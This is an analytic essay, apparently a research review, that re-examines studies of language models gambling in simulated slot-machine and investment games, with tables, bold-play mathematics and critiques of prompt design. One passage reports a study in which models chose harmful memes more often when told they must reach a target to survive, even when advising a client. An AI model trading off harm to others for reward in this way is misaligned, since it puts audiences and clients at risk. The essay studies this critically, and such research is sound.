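| Rule | Bankrupt | Games with at least one bet | Average stake | Bet again after first loss | Bets per game |
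|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program stakes $70 | 2% | 61% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| The model names its stake once, up to $70 | 5% | 87% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| The model names a stake every round, up to $70 | 85% | 97% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| The model names a stake every round, up to $100 | 80% | 96% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

Nearly all of the increase comes between the second rule and the third, when the model can change its stake. Being allowed to bet more doesn't explain the increase, because raising the limit from $70 to $100 adds nothing to it. The drop from 85% to 80% is small enough to be due to chance in 100 games.

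Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger lies in choosing the wager again after a loss, and they attribute the bankruptcies to betting again rather than to large stakes. Persistence clearly changes in the table. The share of games that continue after a first loss rises from 45% to 100%, and the number of bets rises from about two to about sixteen. The table does not support the natural reading of their conclusion, that the model ruins itself by picking a larger stake after a loss. The rule with the most bankruptcies has the lowest average stake, less than half of what the program bets under the first rule. The model could still have started with small stakes and raised them after losses, but we cannot tell from the table whether it did.

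The constant-stake benchmark shows how far persistence alone could go. LLaMA's average stake of about $31 divides $100 into roughly three units. Take a player who has three stakes of $30, never changes the stake and stops after 15 bets at the latest. With k = 3, bankruptcy is possible at bets 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, and the formula gives

0.343 + 0.151 + 0.089 + 0.060 + 0.044 = 0.69.

This player goes bankrupt 69% of the time without ever reacting to a loss. LLaMA went bankrupt 85% of the time, so persistence could account for about four-fifths of its bankruptcies on this benchmark, leaving 16 percentage points for other causes.

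Persistence at an unchanged stake may explain even the 16 points. The limit of 15 is close to LLaMA's average number of bets, but a constant-stake player with that limit averages only about nine, since half the games end within six bets. To average 15.9 bets, a player needs a limit of about 50 and goes bankrupt 86% of the time. Both calculations leave out the last $10 of the balance, which gives a real player a small extra chance. The results also depend on how game lengths vary and on whether a player stops after a set number of bets or on reaching some balance. But persistence could plausibly account for between four-fifths and all of LLaMA's bankruptcies under the third rule, though LLaMA may have escalated its bets as well.

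It is less clear why the freedom to revise the stake makes the model so persistent. It may keep playing because it can make small bets. This explanation fits the first rule well, since a model that has lost $70 under that rule can only bet its last $30 or leave. It fits the second rule less well. The average stake there was about $37, so most players could have afforded the same bet again after one loss, but more than half still stopped. Perhaps LLaMA would have continued if it could have lowered its stake. Or perhaps a prompt that asks for an amount every round steers the model towards naming one. An experiment could separate these explanations by letting the model lower its stake after a loss but not raise it. If bankruptcies stayed near 85%, escalation could not be the cause.

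The four-rule test has covered only LLaMA, the model whose bankruptcy rate differs most between fixed and variable stakes. In another run with a $70 limit and 100 games per group, LLaMA's rate was 6% with fixed stakes and 82% with variable ones. Gemini's rates were 12% and 32%, Gemma's were 1% and 15%, and the two GPT models never went bankrupt under either rule. LLaMA's gap persisted at four settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's replies are.

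### Does the stake climb during a game?

Lee and colleagues found further evidence of escalation in LLaMA. Within a game, the bet-to-balance ratio rose with the round number more consistently under variable betting (average rank correlation 0.44) than under fixed betting (0.11). A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratio rose at every step.

The ratio of stake to balance has the same weakness here as in the loss-chasing score, because it rises when a player repeats the same stake as their balance shrinks. Bankruptcy raises it further, since the last bet takes the whole remaining balance and so has a ratio of 1. LLaMA went bankrupt in 72% of games under variable betting and 0.4% under fixed betting, so the ratio could rise more consistently under variable betting even if the players never raised their stakes in dollars.

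### Persistence in a separate experiment

A separate experiment shows how long a model can keep playing when its bets are small. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026), GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model from 2025, played slot machines as a rich, a middle-income or a poor person. The rich persona had $10,000 and was told to preserve its wealth, the middle-income one had $500 and was told to grow it steadily, and the poor one had $50 and was told to take calculated risks to improve its situation. A win paid twice the stake, and each persona played 150 sessions of at most 50 rounds.

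The poor persona stayed for 37.4 rounds on average, and its median session ran to the limit of 50. The middle persona stayed for 7.8 rounds. The rich persona averaged 1.1 rounds, including the round in which it decided to stop, so it hardly bet at all. The poor persona's bets stayed small, averaging $6.74. Dubedy's counts of decisions and bets suggest that the poor persona chose to stop in only about five of its 150 sessions. The others ended at the limit or when the money ran out.

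Dubedy interprets the pattern using prospect theory: the poor persona takes risks because it sees itself as already behind. The experiment can't establish this, because persona, starting balance and instructions all change together, and the instructions come close to telling the rich persona to leave and the poor one to play. Playing also wasn't always a mistake. On one machine, players won half the time and broke even. On another, the chance of winning rose by five percentage points after each loss, up to 80%, which favored continuing after a loss. Only the third, with a 35% chance of winning, clearly lost money.

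GPT-4.1 barely distinguished the losing machine from the break-even one. It labelled the losing machine's odds "uncertain" in 93% of rounds and rated its fairness only about six points out of 100 lower. A player who cannot tell that a game loses money may keep playing for that reason alone, without trying to win back losses. Dubedy's results support the idea that a model can keep playing for a long time without large bets, but they do not replicate the slot-machine study because the game, model and payout were different.

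All seven models in these two experiments came out in 2024 or 2025, so the bankruptcy rates are weak evidence about models released in 2026. Some evidence suggests that newer models are not automatically more cautious about losses. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compares four OpenAI models on single choices between a certain loss and a gamble that could avoid the loss or make it larger. GPT-4.1 gambled more often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o more often than GPT-4, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did not differ clearly. Each choice was independent, with no earlier loss to recover, so the result is about the risk-taking that prospect theory describes rather than loss chasing.

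## Does a target balance make a model gamble harder?

In the 2026 version of their study, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of a target in their investment game. Four commercial models went bankrupt much more often when the prompt told them to set themselves a target, while the bankruptcy rate of two open-weight models hardly changed. Some of this increase would be expected of a player who cares only about reaching a fixed sum, because in a losing game such a player does best by raising the stake after each loss. But the models also raised their targets during play, which a player with a fixed target would not do.

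### The investment game

The model starts with $100 and sees four options each round. One returns the money and ends the game, and the other three are gambles.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Payout per $1 staked | Average result per $1 | Standard deviation per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low variance | 50% | $1.80 | −$0.10 | $0.90 |
| Middle variance | 25% | $3.60 | −$0.10 | $1.56 |
| High variance | 10% | $9.00 | −$0.10 | $2.70 |

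These are the exact payoffs for the open-weight models, LLaMA and Gemma. For all six models, every gamble lost money on average, and the high-variance gamble had the same expected loss as the low-variance one. A model therefore could not improve its average balance by choosing the high-variance gamble over the low-variance one.

The high-variance gamble is more likely to ruin a player quickly. Someone who bets $50 twice loses both bets 25% of the time on the low-variance gamble and 81% of the time on the high-variance gamble.

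Lee and colleagues used four prompts: one with no additions, one with the goal prompt, one with an instruction to maximise reward, and one with both. They combined these with four stake limits ($10, $30, $50 and $70) and with fixed or variable betting. Under fixed betting, every stake equalled the limit. Each model played 50 games in each combination, for a total of 2,400 games per prompt across all models. With the goal prompt, the program also showed the model its own goal from the previous round.

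The goal prompt raised the share of games ending in bankruptcy from about 19% to about 36%. The models also chose the high-variance gamble more often, in 38 to 42% of decisions instead of 26 to 32%. The instruction to maximise reward did not change the bankruptcy rate on its own.

The difference between the two instructions makes sense. Leaving at once gives the highest average reward, so a model that follows the reward instruction correctly has no reason to bet. But a model that has set itself a target of $150 has a reason to bet, because it would miss the target if it left with $100.

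### Which models changed

| Model | Bankrupt, no goal prompt | Bankrupt, goal prompt | Difference in points (95% interval) | High-variance choices, no goal prompt | High-variance choices, goal prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.1% | 49.5% | +33.4 (29.0 to 37.6) | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.9% | 33.2% | +27.4 (23.7 to 31.0) | 35.8% | 51.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 51.4% | 67.6% | +16.2 (11.5 to 20.9) | 88.1% | 93.3% |
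| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 21.4% | 42.4% | +21.0 (16.5 to 25.4) | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 7.0% | 10.8% | +3.7 (1.0 to 6.6) | 20.5% | 28.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.6% | 10.9% | +0.3 (−2.8 to 3.3) | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The goal prompt raised bankruptcy by 24.5 points in the four commercial models taken together. In the two open-weight models the increase was 2.0 points, with an interval from −0.1 to +4.1, so it may be zero. The difference between the groups may not come from the models alone, because the order of the options in their prompts also differed. The prompts for the commercial models listed the options from the safe exit to the longest odds, and those for the open-weight models used the opposite order.

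LLaMA also played this game very differently from the slot machine. Under variable betting, it placed fewer than two bets per game on average and took the safe exit in 723 of 800 games, so a target had little chance to affect its play.

Claude almost never chose the high-variance gamble, yet its bankruptcy rate doubled, so the extra bankruptcies must have come from staking more, moving to the middle gamble or leaving less often. Gemini chose the high-variance gamble in nearly nine out of ten decisions even without the goal prompt. The pooled share of 26 to 32% is therefore not typical of either model.

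The stake limit had a larger effect than the goal. Under fixed betting, raising the limit from $10 to $70 increased bankruptcy by about 41 percentage points, while the goal prompt added 17 points across all the games. Gemma shows how much the limit can matter. It took the safe exit in 786 of its 800 variable-betting games, so at least 158 of its roughly 172 bankruptcies must have come from fixed betting, where the program set the stake.

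### Unfinished replies and the reward instruction

The figures for the two GPT models are the least reliable, because for many of their choices the program recorded the last option mentioned in an unfinished reply. The menu for these models ended with the high-variance gamble, so the program could easily count a reply that discussed the options in order as a choice of that gamble.

Among the GPT replies that stated a decision, the share of high-variance choices was about 5% without the goal prompt, 20% with it, and 26% when the prompt also asked for maximum reward. The goal prompt still raised the share, but the shares in the table are far too high. The GPT bankruptcy rates depend on the same recorded choices, so the two largest effects in the table come from the two models whose choices were recorded least reliably.

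For Claude and Gemini, which gave complete replies, bankruptcy rose from 34.2% to 52.8% when Lee and colleagues added the goal prompt without the reward instruction, and from 38.5% to 57.2% when they added it with the instruction. Both increases are about 19 points, a better estimate of the effect than the 24.5 points for all four commercial models. The reward instruction itself seems to add about four points in these two models.

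On the slot machine, the reward instruction raised the ratio of stake to balance more than the goal prompt did (0.056 versus 0.050, in a regression on the variable-betting games of LLaMA and Gemma). One possible reason is that the slot-machine prompt often left out the odds, while the investment game always gave them. Without the odds, it is less clear from the prompt that the game loses money, so "maximize your reward" could lead a model to keep playing.

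A target also affected Gemma much more on the slot machine than in the investment game, where it had little or no effect. In a slot machine test with 50 decisions per prompt, Gemma chose to stop in 64% of decisions without the goal prompt and 6% with it. The goal prompt also raised its average stake from about 5% of the balance to about 22%.

### Why a target can justify raising the stake

Suppose a player at the slot machine has $100 and wants $120. The player cares only about reaching $120, so ending with $119 is as bad as ending with nothing. A win adds twice the stake, so a $10 bet is just enough. If it loses, the player has $90 and must bet $15 to reach $120 in one win. The table shows four bets by this player.

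| Bet | Balance before | Stake | Balance after a win | Balance after a loss | Chance of having reached $120 by now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $10 | $120 | $90 | 30% |
| 2 | $90 | $15 | $120 | $75 | 51% |
| 3 | $75 | $22.50 | $120 | $52.50 | 66% |
| 4 | $52.50 | $33.75 | $120 | $18.75 | 76% |

The player raises the stake after every loss, both in dollars and as a share of the balance. This player would qualify as a strong loss chaser on both versions of Lee and colleagues' loss-chasing score.

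The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage called this strategy bold play. They proved that in a losing game no other strategy gives a better chance of reaching a fixed target. If B is the balance, T the target and b the net odds, the bold stake is

min(B, (T − B)/b).

The player stakes just enough to reach the target, or everything if the balance is too small for that. Shepp (2009) gives this rule for bets with unequal payouts and notes that other strategies can do equally well, so a player who departs from it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

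After four losses, $18.75 remains. If the player stops there, the average final balance is

0.76 × $120 + 0.24 × $18.75 = $95.69,

using the unrounded probabilities. This is $4.31 less than the player would have kept by not betting at all. But a player who cares only about the target has no use for $18.75 and should stake all of it. Carrying on in this way until the money reaches $120 or runs out raises the chance of success to about 79%, and the other 21% of games end in bankruptcy.

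No strategy can give a player who starts with $100 more than a 100/120, or 83%, chance of reaching $120. Every bet loses money on average, so the average final balance cannot exceed $100. If the player reaches $120 with probability p, the average is at least 120p, so p is at most 100/120. The same reasoning limits the chance to 50% for a target of $200 and 20% for $500.

Smaller bets reach the target less often than bold play. A player who keeps staking $10 until the balance reaches at least $120 or runs out succeeds about 71% of the time, and a player who keeps staking $5 succeeds about 61% of the time. Players who make smaller bets also stake more in total, so they expect to lose more. The $10 player stakes about $126 per game on average, compared with about $52 for bold play. Small bets are better if the player has an edge. *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry* (2011) reports that, for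 even-money bets, the minimum stake is the best choice when the chance of winning is above one half.

### Whether the theorem applies to the models

The slot machine meets the theorem's main condition, which is that the game must be a losing one. Chen et al., in *On optimality of bold play for primitive casinos*, define a losing game as one where the chance of winning is below 1/(1 + b). With b = 2, that limit is one third, and the slot machine pays out 30% of the time.

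Some of the theorem's other conditions hold only roughly. In the theorem, the gambler can stake any amount, while the slot machine accepts only whole dollars from $5 up. This makes little difference in the example, because stakes of $23 and $34 work as well as $22.50 and $33.75. Dubins and Savage also assumed that the gambler knows the chance of winning, which many of the slot-machine prompts left out. Berry, Heath and Sudderth (1974), in *Red-and-Black with Unknown Win Probability*, found strategies for even-money bets that come close to the best result whatever the chance of winning. So a gambler who doesn't know the odds can still have reason to aim at a target.

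The stake limits in the investment game are a bigger problem. *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* (Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth, 1972) showed that, for even-money bets, staking as boldly as the limit allows is still best under some limits but not necessarily under others. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2018) extended the negative result to more cases. The theorem therefore doesn't determine exactly how much a model should bet when it may stake at most $30 or $70.

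In the investment game, a player can also pursue a target by taking longer odds. A player who bets $100 on the low-variance gamble and then bets the whole payout on it again has a 25% chance of ending with $324. A single $100 bet on the middle gamble gives the same 25% chance of $360. The single bet pays more because the player takes the 10% average loss only once. For a distant target, long odds can therefore be better than a series of safer bets. A sensible player might choose the high-variance gamble more often after setting a high target, as the models did.

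Claude and LLaMA played the slot machine for much longer than bold play would require. With a target of $120, bold play needs about three bets on average, while the two models made about 28 per game under variable betting. Claude finished those games with an average of $48. Even if all of that money had come from games that ended at exactly $120, Claude would have reached the target in only 40% of its games, about half as often as a bold player. These figures include games without the goal prompt, so Claude may have done better when it had a target. Still, they show that a model can raise its stakes or keep playing without pursuing any target well.

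### Targets that move

A model playing for a fixed target should stop when it reaches that target. Lee and colleagues counted the games in which a model raised its target during play. Their first count also treated phrases such as "reach $X" as targets. By that count, the models raised their targets in 48 to 50% of games with the goal prompt and in 11 to 17% without it.

A stricter count includes only goals that the model stated outright. By this count, the rate for the commercial models was 37% with the goal prompt alone and 29% with both instructions. For the open-weight models, the rates were 25% and 31%. Without the goal prompt, all rates were zero or close to it.

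After setting a target, models raised it in a quarter to somewhat over a third of games. The zero rates without a target instruction are not very informative, because a model that never sets a target cannot raise one. For the open-weight models, the program also recorded a target only when the prompt included that instruction, so the rate without it had to be zero.

In one investment game, GPT-4o-mini had doubled its money to $200. It could have left with the $200, but it set a target of at least $500 "to provide a substantial buffer for future rounds". By the bound given earlier, a player with $200 has at most a 40% chance of reaching $500 in a losing game.

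Repeatedly raising a target turns a good chance of success into a poor one. Suppose a player starts with $100, aims for $120 and raises the target by a fifth each time it is within reach. The next targets are $144, $172.80 and $207.36. The player has at most an 83% chance of reaching $120, but at most a 48% chance of reaching $207.36. A player who never stops raising the target will eventually lose everything.

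A model can also raise its target before reaching it, perhaps because it misstates its earlier plan or makes an arithmetic mistake, so a raised target is not always a refusal to stop. Lee and colleagues tried another rule that counts a change only after the balance has reached the current target. Under this rule, all four commercial models still raised their targets more often with the goal prompt. This is better evidence that models often keep playing after they reach a target, although Lee and colleagues do not report the rates under this rule.

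The instruction may encourage models to change their targets. The goal prompt on the slot machine reads "First, set a target amount yourself", and the program repeats it every round. The sample prompt lists earlier bets and balances but no earlier target, so a model may simply be following the instruction again with a new balance. This explanation is weaker for the investment game, where the program shows the previous goal. Researchers could test the explanation by asking for a target once, before the first bet, and showing that same target in every later round.

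Zhang (2009) describes a mathematical problem in which a gambler's target rises because his debt to a loan shark grows by a fixed percentage with each bet, and reports that bold play is then no longer always the best strategy. The models' situation is different because they chose to raise their targets, while this gambler knows in advance how his will grow and cannot stop it.

Raising the target also does not always lead to bankruptcy. Gemma raised its target in 35% of its investment games with the goal prompt, and its bankruptcy rate stayed at about 11%. It almost always chose safer gambles and usually exited before going bankrupt.

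### Who chose the target

Bold play shows that raising the stake can make sense once a model has a target, but it does not explain why the model should want that target. When the model chooses its own target, that choice also needs explaining. In Lee and colleagues' games, a model could set a target of $100 and leave with the money it had. A model that chose $200 instead accepted at least a 50% chance of missing it, however well it played.

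Models come closest to human loss chasing when they adopt their starting balance as a target after losing. In the investment game, GPT-4o-mini had $70 left when it wrote of recovering its loss and set a target of $100. In round 10 of a game with a $10 stake limit, Claude had $66 and calculated that it needed another $34 to reach its target of at least $100.

Claude could recover $34 in a single bet only by taking the high-variance gamble, which had a 10% chance of doing so. A low-variance bet would add at most $8, and a middle bet at most $26. The break-even effect would favour the high-variance gamble, but Claude rarely chose it. Its stated wish to get back to $100 may therefore have affected how long it played more than which gamble it took.

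Both examples come from games with the goal prompt. They show that a model can use its starting balance as a target, but not how often it would do so without being asked for a target. The model may also choose that balance just because it is a convenient round number. To test this, researchers could start some games at $70 and let others fall to $70 from $100, then compare the targets the model sets.

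### Targets and survival rules set by the user

When a user sets the target, a model that takes large risks to reach it may be doing what the user asked. Experiments outside gambling suggest that a target can increase risk-taking even before any losses. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten models chose internet memes to post over many rounds in a simulated market. Popular memes earned points. Harmful memes often earned the most, but moderators removed 30% of them. In one condition, the prompt said that the models had to reach a target to stay in the market.

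All ten models then chose harmful memes more often, by 14.8 percentage points on average. The rate of harmful choices showed no clear upward trend over the rounds, so the models did not adopt the risky strategy gradually as losses accumulated. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the elimination rule mattered more than the reward or the threatening language. Six of the ten models earned a lower return under pressure, and the return of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 fell by more than four-fifths.

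Concern for the model's own place in the market can't be the whole explanation. When Sakib and colleagues had three of the models advise a client instead of investing for themselves, the models chose harmful memes even more often, by an average of 9.1 points. The experiment is also an imperfect comparison with gambling, because a model that picks a harmful meme compromises on ethics as well as accepting a risk of removal.

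A survival rule can also make a gamble profitable. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes a game in which a player starts with $1 and chooses between two coins each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin pays $10 half the time and costs $10 the other half. A player who runs out of money must stop but does not owe the rest of a $10 loss.

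With $1 in hand, the player can lose only $1 on the gold coin but has an even chance of winning $10. In a three-round game, starting with the gold coin gives an average final balance of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for silver. In a ten-round game, starting with silver is better because a player who goes broke early misses too many later rounds.

Three models that reason at length before answering (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one. Two models that don't reason this way chose silver in both. When the prompt told the reasoning models to think as little as possible, they chose silver in the short game too. The test was informal and had too few replies to give reliable rates. Still, it shows that risk-taking close to ruin can come from a correct calculation, even when there is no earlier loss to recover.

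The prospect of running out of money can make a model more cautious, or lead it to place larger bets. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models played poker against copies of themselves while the forced bets, called blinds, rose through four levels. Each level had 30 runs of 100 hands. As the blinds rose, the models generally took fewer risks. When only one player started with a smaller stack of chips, the effect depended on the model.

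## How much depends on the wording of the prompt?

The goal prompt is one of five optional additions to the slot-machine prompt in the study by Lee and colleagues. In the 2026 version, the basic prompt is short and includes the line "You are playing a slot machine game at a casino" and notices of losing streaks.

Lee and colleagues call these additions to the prompt "modules". Besides the goal prompt, they include a reward module, which is an instruction to maximise rewards. The hidden-pattern module hints that the machine may follow a pattern, although the program draws every result at random. The payout module gives the triple payout, and the win-rate module gives the 30% chance of winning.

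The wording alone doesn't seem to produce the behaviour in every model. In one experiment, the two small GPT models stopped going bankrupt when the prompt left these sentences out, but Gemini didn't. LLaMA often went bankrupt even when told that stopping was the best choice.

### More modules, more bankruptcies

Lee and colleagues grouped the variable-betting games of GPT-4o-mini, Claude-3.5-Haiku, Gemma and LLaMA by the number of modules in the prompt. They report bankruptcy rates for zero, one and five modules. The other three rates in the table can be calculated from their figures for smaller groups of prompts.

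| Modules in the prompt | Different prompts | Games | Bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 11.5% |
| 1 | 5 | 1,000 | 16.3% |
| 2 | 10 | 2,000 | 25.0% |
| 3 | 10 | 2,000 | 33.4% |
| 4 | 5 | 1,000 | 43.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 200 | 59.0% |

LLaMA's very high bankruptcy rate can't explain the whole increase. Even if LLaMA had never gone bankrupt without modules and had always gone bankrupt with all five, the average for the other three models would still have risen from 15% to 45%.

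With variable betting and a $70 stake limit, GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in 40% of games and GPT-4.1-mini in 56% when the prompt included all five modules. Neither ever went bankrupt with the basic prompt. Gemini's rate was 34% with the basic prompt and 62% with all five modules. The modules therefore account for all the GPT bankruptcies at this limit, but for less than half of Gemini's.

In the 2025 version, Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.991 between the number of modules and the bankruptcy rate, and they conclude that complex prompts drive the behaviour. But the correlation would be just as high if complexity had no effect of its own. Each module appears in one-fifth of the one-module prompts, two-fifths of the two-module prompts, and so on, so if each module adds a fixed amount to the bankruptcy rate, the average rises in a straight line with the number of modules. The increases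 in the table do get larger, from about 5 percentage points for the first module to 15 for the last, so the modules may reinforce each other.

An appendix to the 2025 version also suggests that which modules a prompt contains matters more than how many. GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in 25% of games when the prompt had only the reward and payout modules, and in 22% when it had all five. These figures seem to be averages over fixed and variable betting. A direct test of prompt length would add sentences unrelated to betting, such as the casino's opening hours.

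Lee and colleagues single out the goal, reward and payout modules as strongly increasing risk, but not the hidden-pattern module. Still, the hint of a hidden pattern gives a model a reason to keep playing, because more rounds might reveal the pattern. At the minimum stake of $5, each extra round costs only 50 cents on average. Long play with small bets is therefore weak evidence of loss chasing when the prompt contains this hint.

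Models can also find patterns without a hint. In a game with only the reward module, Claude wrongly inferred that smaller bets might help because its recent $5 bets had won and its $10 bets had lost. This error favoured more cautious betting.

### Stating the odds

Models went bankrupt more often when the prompt included both the payout and the win rate than when it included one or neither, even though the two figures together are enough to calculate that the game loses money. The difference was 5.2 points for GPT-4o-mini, 15.7 for Claude, 2.8 for Gemma and 8.9 for LLaMA.

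Lee and colleagues attribute the higher bankruptcy rate under prompts with both figures to the number of modules, because these prompts contain 3.5 modules on average and the others about 2.2. When they compare only prompts with the same number of modules, bankruptcy is lower with both figures, by 5.6 points with two modules, 8.3 with three and 4.8 with four.

This reversal shows only that the odds modules are less dangerous than the modules they replace, not that stating the odds protects a model. A two-module prompt with both odds modules leaves out the goal, reward and hidden-pattern modules, while every other two-module prompt contains at least one of them.

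The first comparison is the better test of how adding the odds affects the results. Lee and colleagues used every combination of modules, so the goal, reward and hidden-pattern modules each appear in exactly half of the prompts in both sets, and the sets differ only in their odds modules.

Both results make sense if the modules' effects roughly add up. The first comparison then implies that the two odds modules together raise the bankruptcy rate by about 12 percentage points, or 6 each. Going from zero to five modules raises it by 47.5 points, which leaves about 12 for each of the other three. Prompts with both odds modules should therefore have bankruptcy rates 6 to 8 points lower than other prompts with the same number of modules, which is close to what Lee and colleagues found.

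Stating the payout in the prompt may cause most of the harm, since a triple payout sounds attractive to a player who doesn't know how rarely it comes. In the 2025 version, which covers a different set of four models, the payout module raised bankruptcy by 8.7% (probably percentage points), while the win-rate module lowered it slightly.

In the same version, Lee and colleagues criticise two GPT-4o-mini replies for mentioning the payout but not the 70% chance of losing. Both replies came from prompts without the win-rate module. If the basic prompt also left out the odds, as the 2026 version indicates, the model had not been given that figure.

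### Telling the model that the game loses money

With the odds modules, the model still has to calculate the expected value itself. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues told the model that the game has a negative expected value and that stopping at once maximises expected value. Five models played with and without this instruction at a $70 limit, with 100 games in each group.

| Model | Fixed, no instruction | Fixed, instruction | Variable, no instruction | Variable, instruction |
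|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12% | 0% | 32% | 2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6% | 7% | 82% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1% | 1% | 15% | 0% |

The average gap between fixed and variable betting fell from 22.0 to 8.2 points. That average includes the two GPT models, which had no gap to reduce. For the other three models, the average gap fell from about 37 to 14 points.

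Gemini and Gemma almost stopped going bankrupt, which suggests that they had no strong preference for risk. They may have misread the task, either by not realizing that the game loses money or by assuming that a player at a casino is supposed to play. But they may also have just followed the instruction, since it states the best action as well as the reason for it.

Researchers could test this by stating the average loss of ten cents per dollar and leaving out the advice to stop. They could also put the full instruction into a game whose stated odds favour the player, where a model that had only been following the advice would still stop.

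LLaMA still went bankrupt in 47% of its variable games. A lack of information can't explain those bankruptcies, because the prompt gave both the conclusion and the reason for it. They also don't show that LLaMA prefers risk, since it is a small model and may fail to connect a sentence about expected value with the bet it is about to make. Asking the model whether another bet would raise or lower the average final balance would help, because a model that answers correctly and then bets has a different problem from one that answers wrongly. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of models playing a repeated game about AI development races, recommends reporting how well models understand a game alongside the choices they make.

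Research on auctions also suggests that explaining consequences works better than changing a prompt's emphasis. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested several rewordings on four families of models. One presented outcomes as losses from an initial sum and told the model to think about what it might lose. None of these rewordings consistently improved bidding, and descriptions of how the payoffs work were more useful.

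### Showing the model how someone else played

Lee and colleagues also placed a worked example in the prompt, showing either a cautious player or one who escalates. They compared the two examples in three commercial models under fixed and variable betting, for six comparisons in total. Only Gemini under variable betting showed a clear difference, going bankrupt in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the escalating one. Several of the other comparisons had no bankruptcies or almost none, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

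LLaMA's rate under variable betting was nearly the same with the cautious example (81.5%) as with the escalating one (82.0%), although it was far enough from 0% and 100% to have changed more. Changing the temperature had not removed LLaMA's gap between fixed and variable betting either.

Because of an arithmetic error in both examples, the balance after a win was one stake too high, as if the machine paid four times the stake. At a 30% win rate, a fourfold payout would give the player an average profit of 20 cents per dollar bet. The error was larger in the escalating example, where the winning stake was $40, compared with $20 in the other. Gemini may therefore have been responding to a game that looked profitable as well as to the player's style.

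The error may also have affected LLaMA's fixed games. LLaMA went bankrupt in about 19% of them with either example, compared with 6% in the separate run without examples. That comparison is only suggestive, because the two runs may have differed in other ways.

### Roles and moods

Giving the model a persona in the prompt can change its play more than any of the modules does. *Humans Are More Diverse* tested personas with different appetites for risk. Moving from the lowest to the highest appetite raised unsafe play by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among 341 human players, scores on an earlier risk task had almost no relation to how they played. The study therefore treats a persona as an instruction about how to act, and its effect as little evidence of any stable preference in the model.

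In Dubedy's slot-machine experiment, too, the role, together with its starting balance and instructions, seems to have determined how long the model played, with little sign that losses kept it playing. The poor persona played far longer than the rich one, but its own ratings of risk hardly changed over 50 rounds, and its bets stayed about the same after winning and losing streaks. The middle-income persona bet about $30 after two or more wins and $25 after losses, so any chasing it did was win chasing.

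Prompting the model into a mood has weaker effects. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (Ho, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws 100 times from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 per draw but lose money in the long run because of large penalties, while the other two pay $50 and make a profit. Before playing, the model wrote an imagined scene meant to evoke an emotion such as anger or sadness without naming it, and the scene stayed in its context during the game.

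Most comparisons with a neutral condition showed no significant difference. Anger had an effect in a few cases, but not always in the same direction. With one agent design, it made Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, settle on a single deck about 11 draws earlier, while GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, settled later. With another design, GPT-oss-20b recovered less from a bad first 20 draws when the scene evoked anger. That result is the closest to loss chasing, because the model stayed with losing decks. But players in this task cannot stop or choose a stake, so the task cannot show whether anger would make a model raise its stakes or refuse to leave.

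### The casino, the streak message and the money left over

All 32 slot-machine prompts contain the casino line, so comparing them cannot show how much that line affects betting. It may lead a model to keep betting because that fits a casino setting. Researchers could test this by presenting the same odds, stakes and history as a choice between numbers, without mentioning a casino.

Such comparisons exist for single decisions. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) gave five models choices set in worded scenarios, then presented the mathematics alone. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), GPT-4o was close to risk-neutral when choosing between plain gambles, valuing them at about their average payoff. A player who valued the slot machine that way would leave at once. This is only a hint that the setting adds to the risk-taking, because GPT-4o is a larger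 model than GPT-4o-mini.

Lee and colleagues' investment game has no casino, but it differs in too many other ways to isolate the casino's effect. Still, Gemini had a high bankruptcy rate in that game, so it can lose everything even without a casino.

The streak message, which describes the player's position in terms of losses, is a second possible cue. Such wording can strongly affect a single choice. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the same options described as gains and as losses. The share of safe choices was 27 to 79 percentage points lower under the loss wording, depending on the model.

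*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found a similar shift in the advice of seven models, and it was just as large when the researchers paraphrased the questions. The shift was about five times larger when the good outcome had a 20% chance than when it had an 80% chance. The slot machine's 30% is close to the 20% level, where wording mattered most.

The message may have had a smaller effect in the slot-machine game. According to the 2025 version, it appears only after three or more losses in a row, begins with the word "Warning", and has no counterpart for wins. If it strongly encouraged or discouraged betting, how often models continue should change sharply at the third loss, but the average across the four models stayed between 76% and 80% for losing streaks of one to five rounds. A run without the message is still necessary, because opposite reactions in different models could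 cancel out and longer streaks come from a different selection of games.

The prompt lets the model stop and keep its balance, but it doesn't state that the money will be worth anything after the game. If the money is worth nothing, leaving with $55 is no better than losing it, and the model has no reason to avoid another bet. The expected-value standard assumes that the remaining dollars count. An experiment could test this by adding one sentence saying that a user will receive the final balance, without mentioning the odds or advising the model to stop. If bankruptcies then fell sharply, the models had probably been treating the dollars as points in a game.

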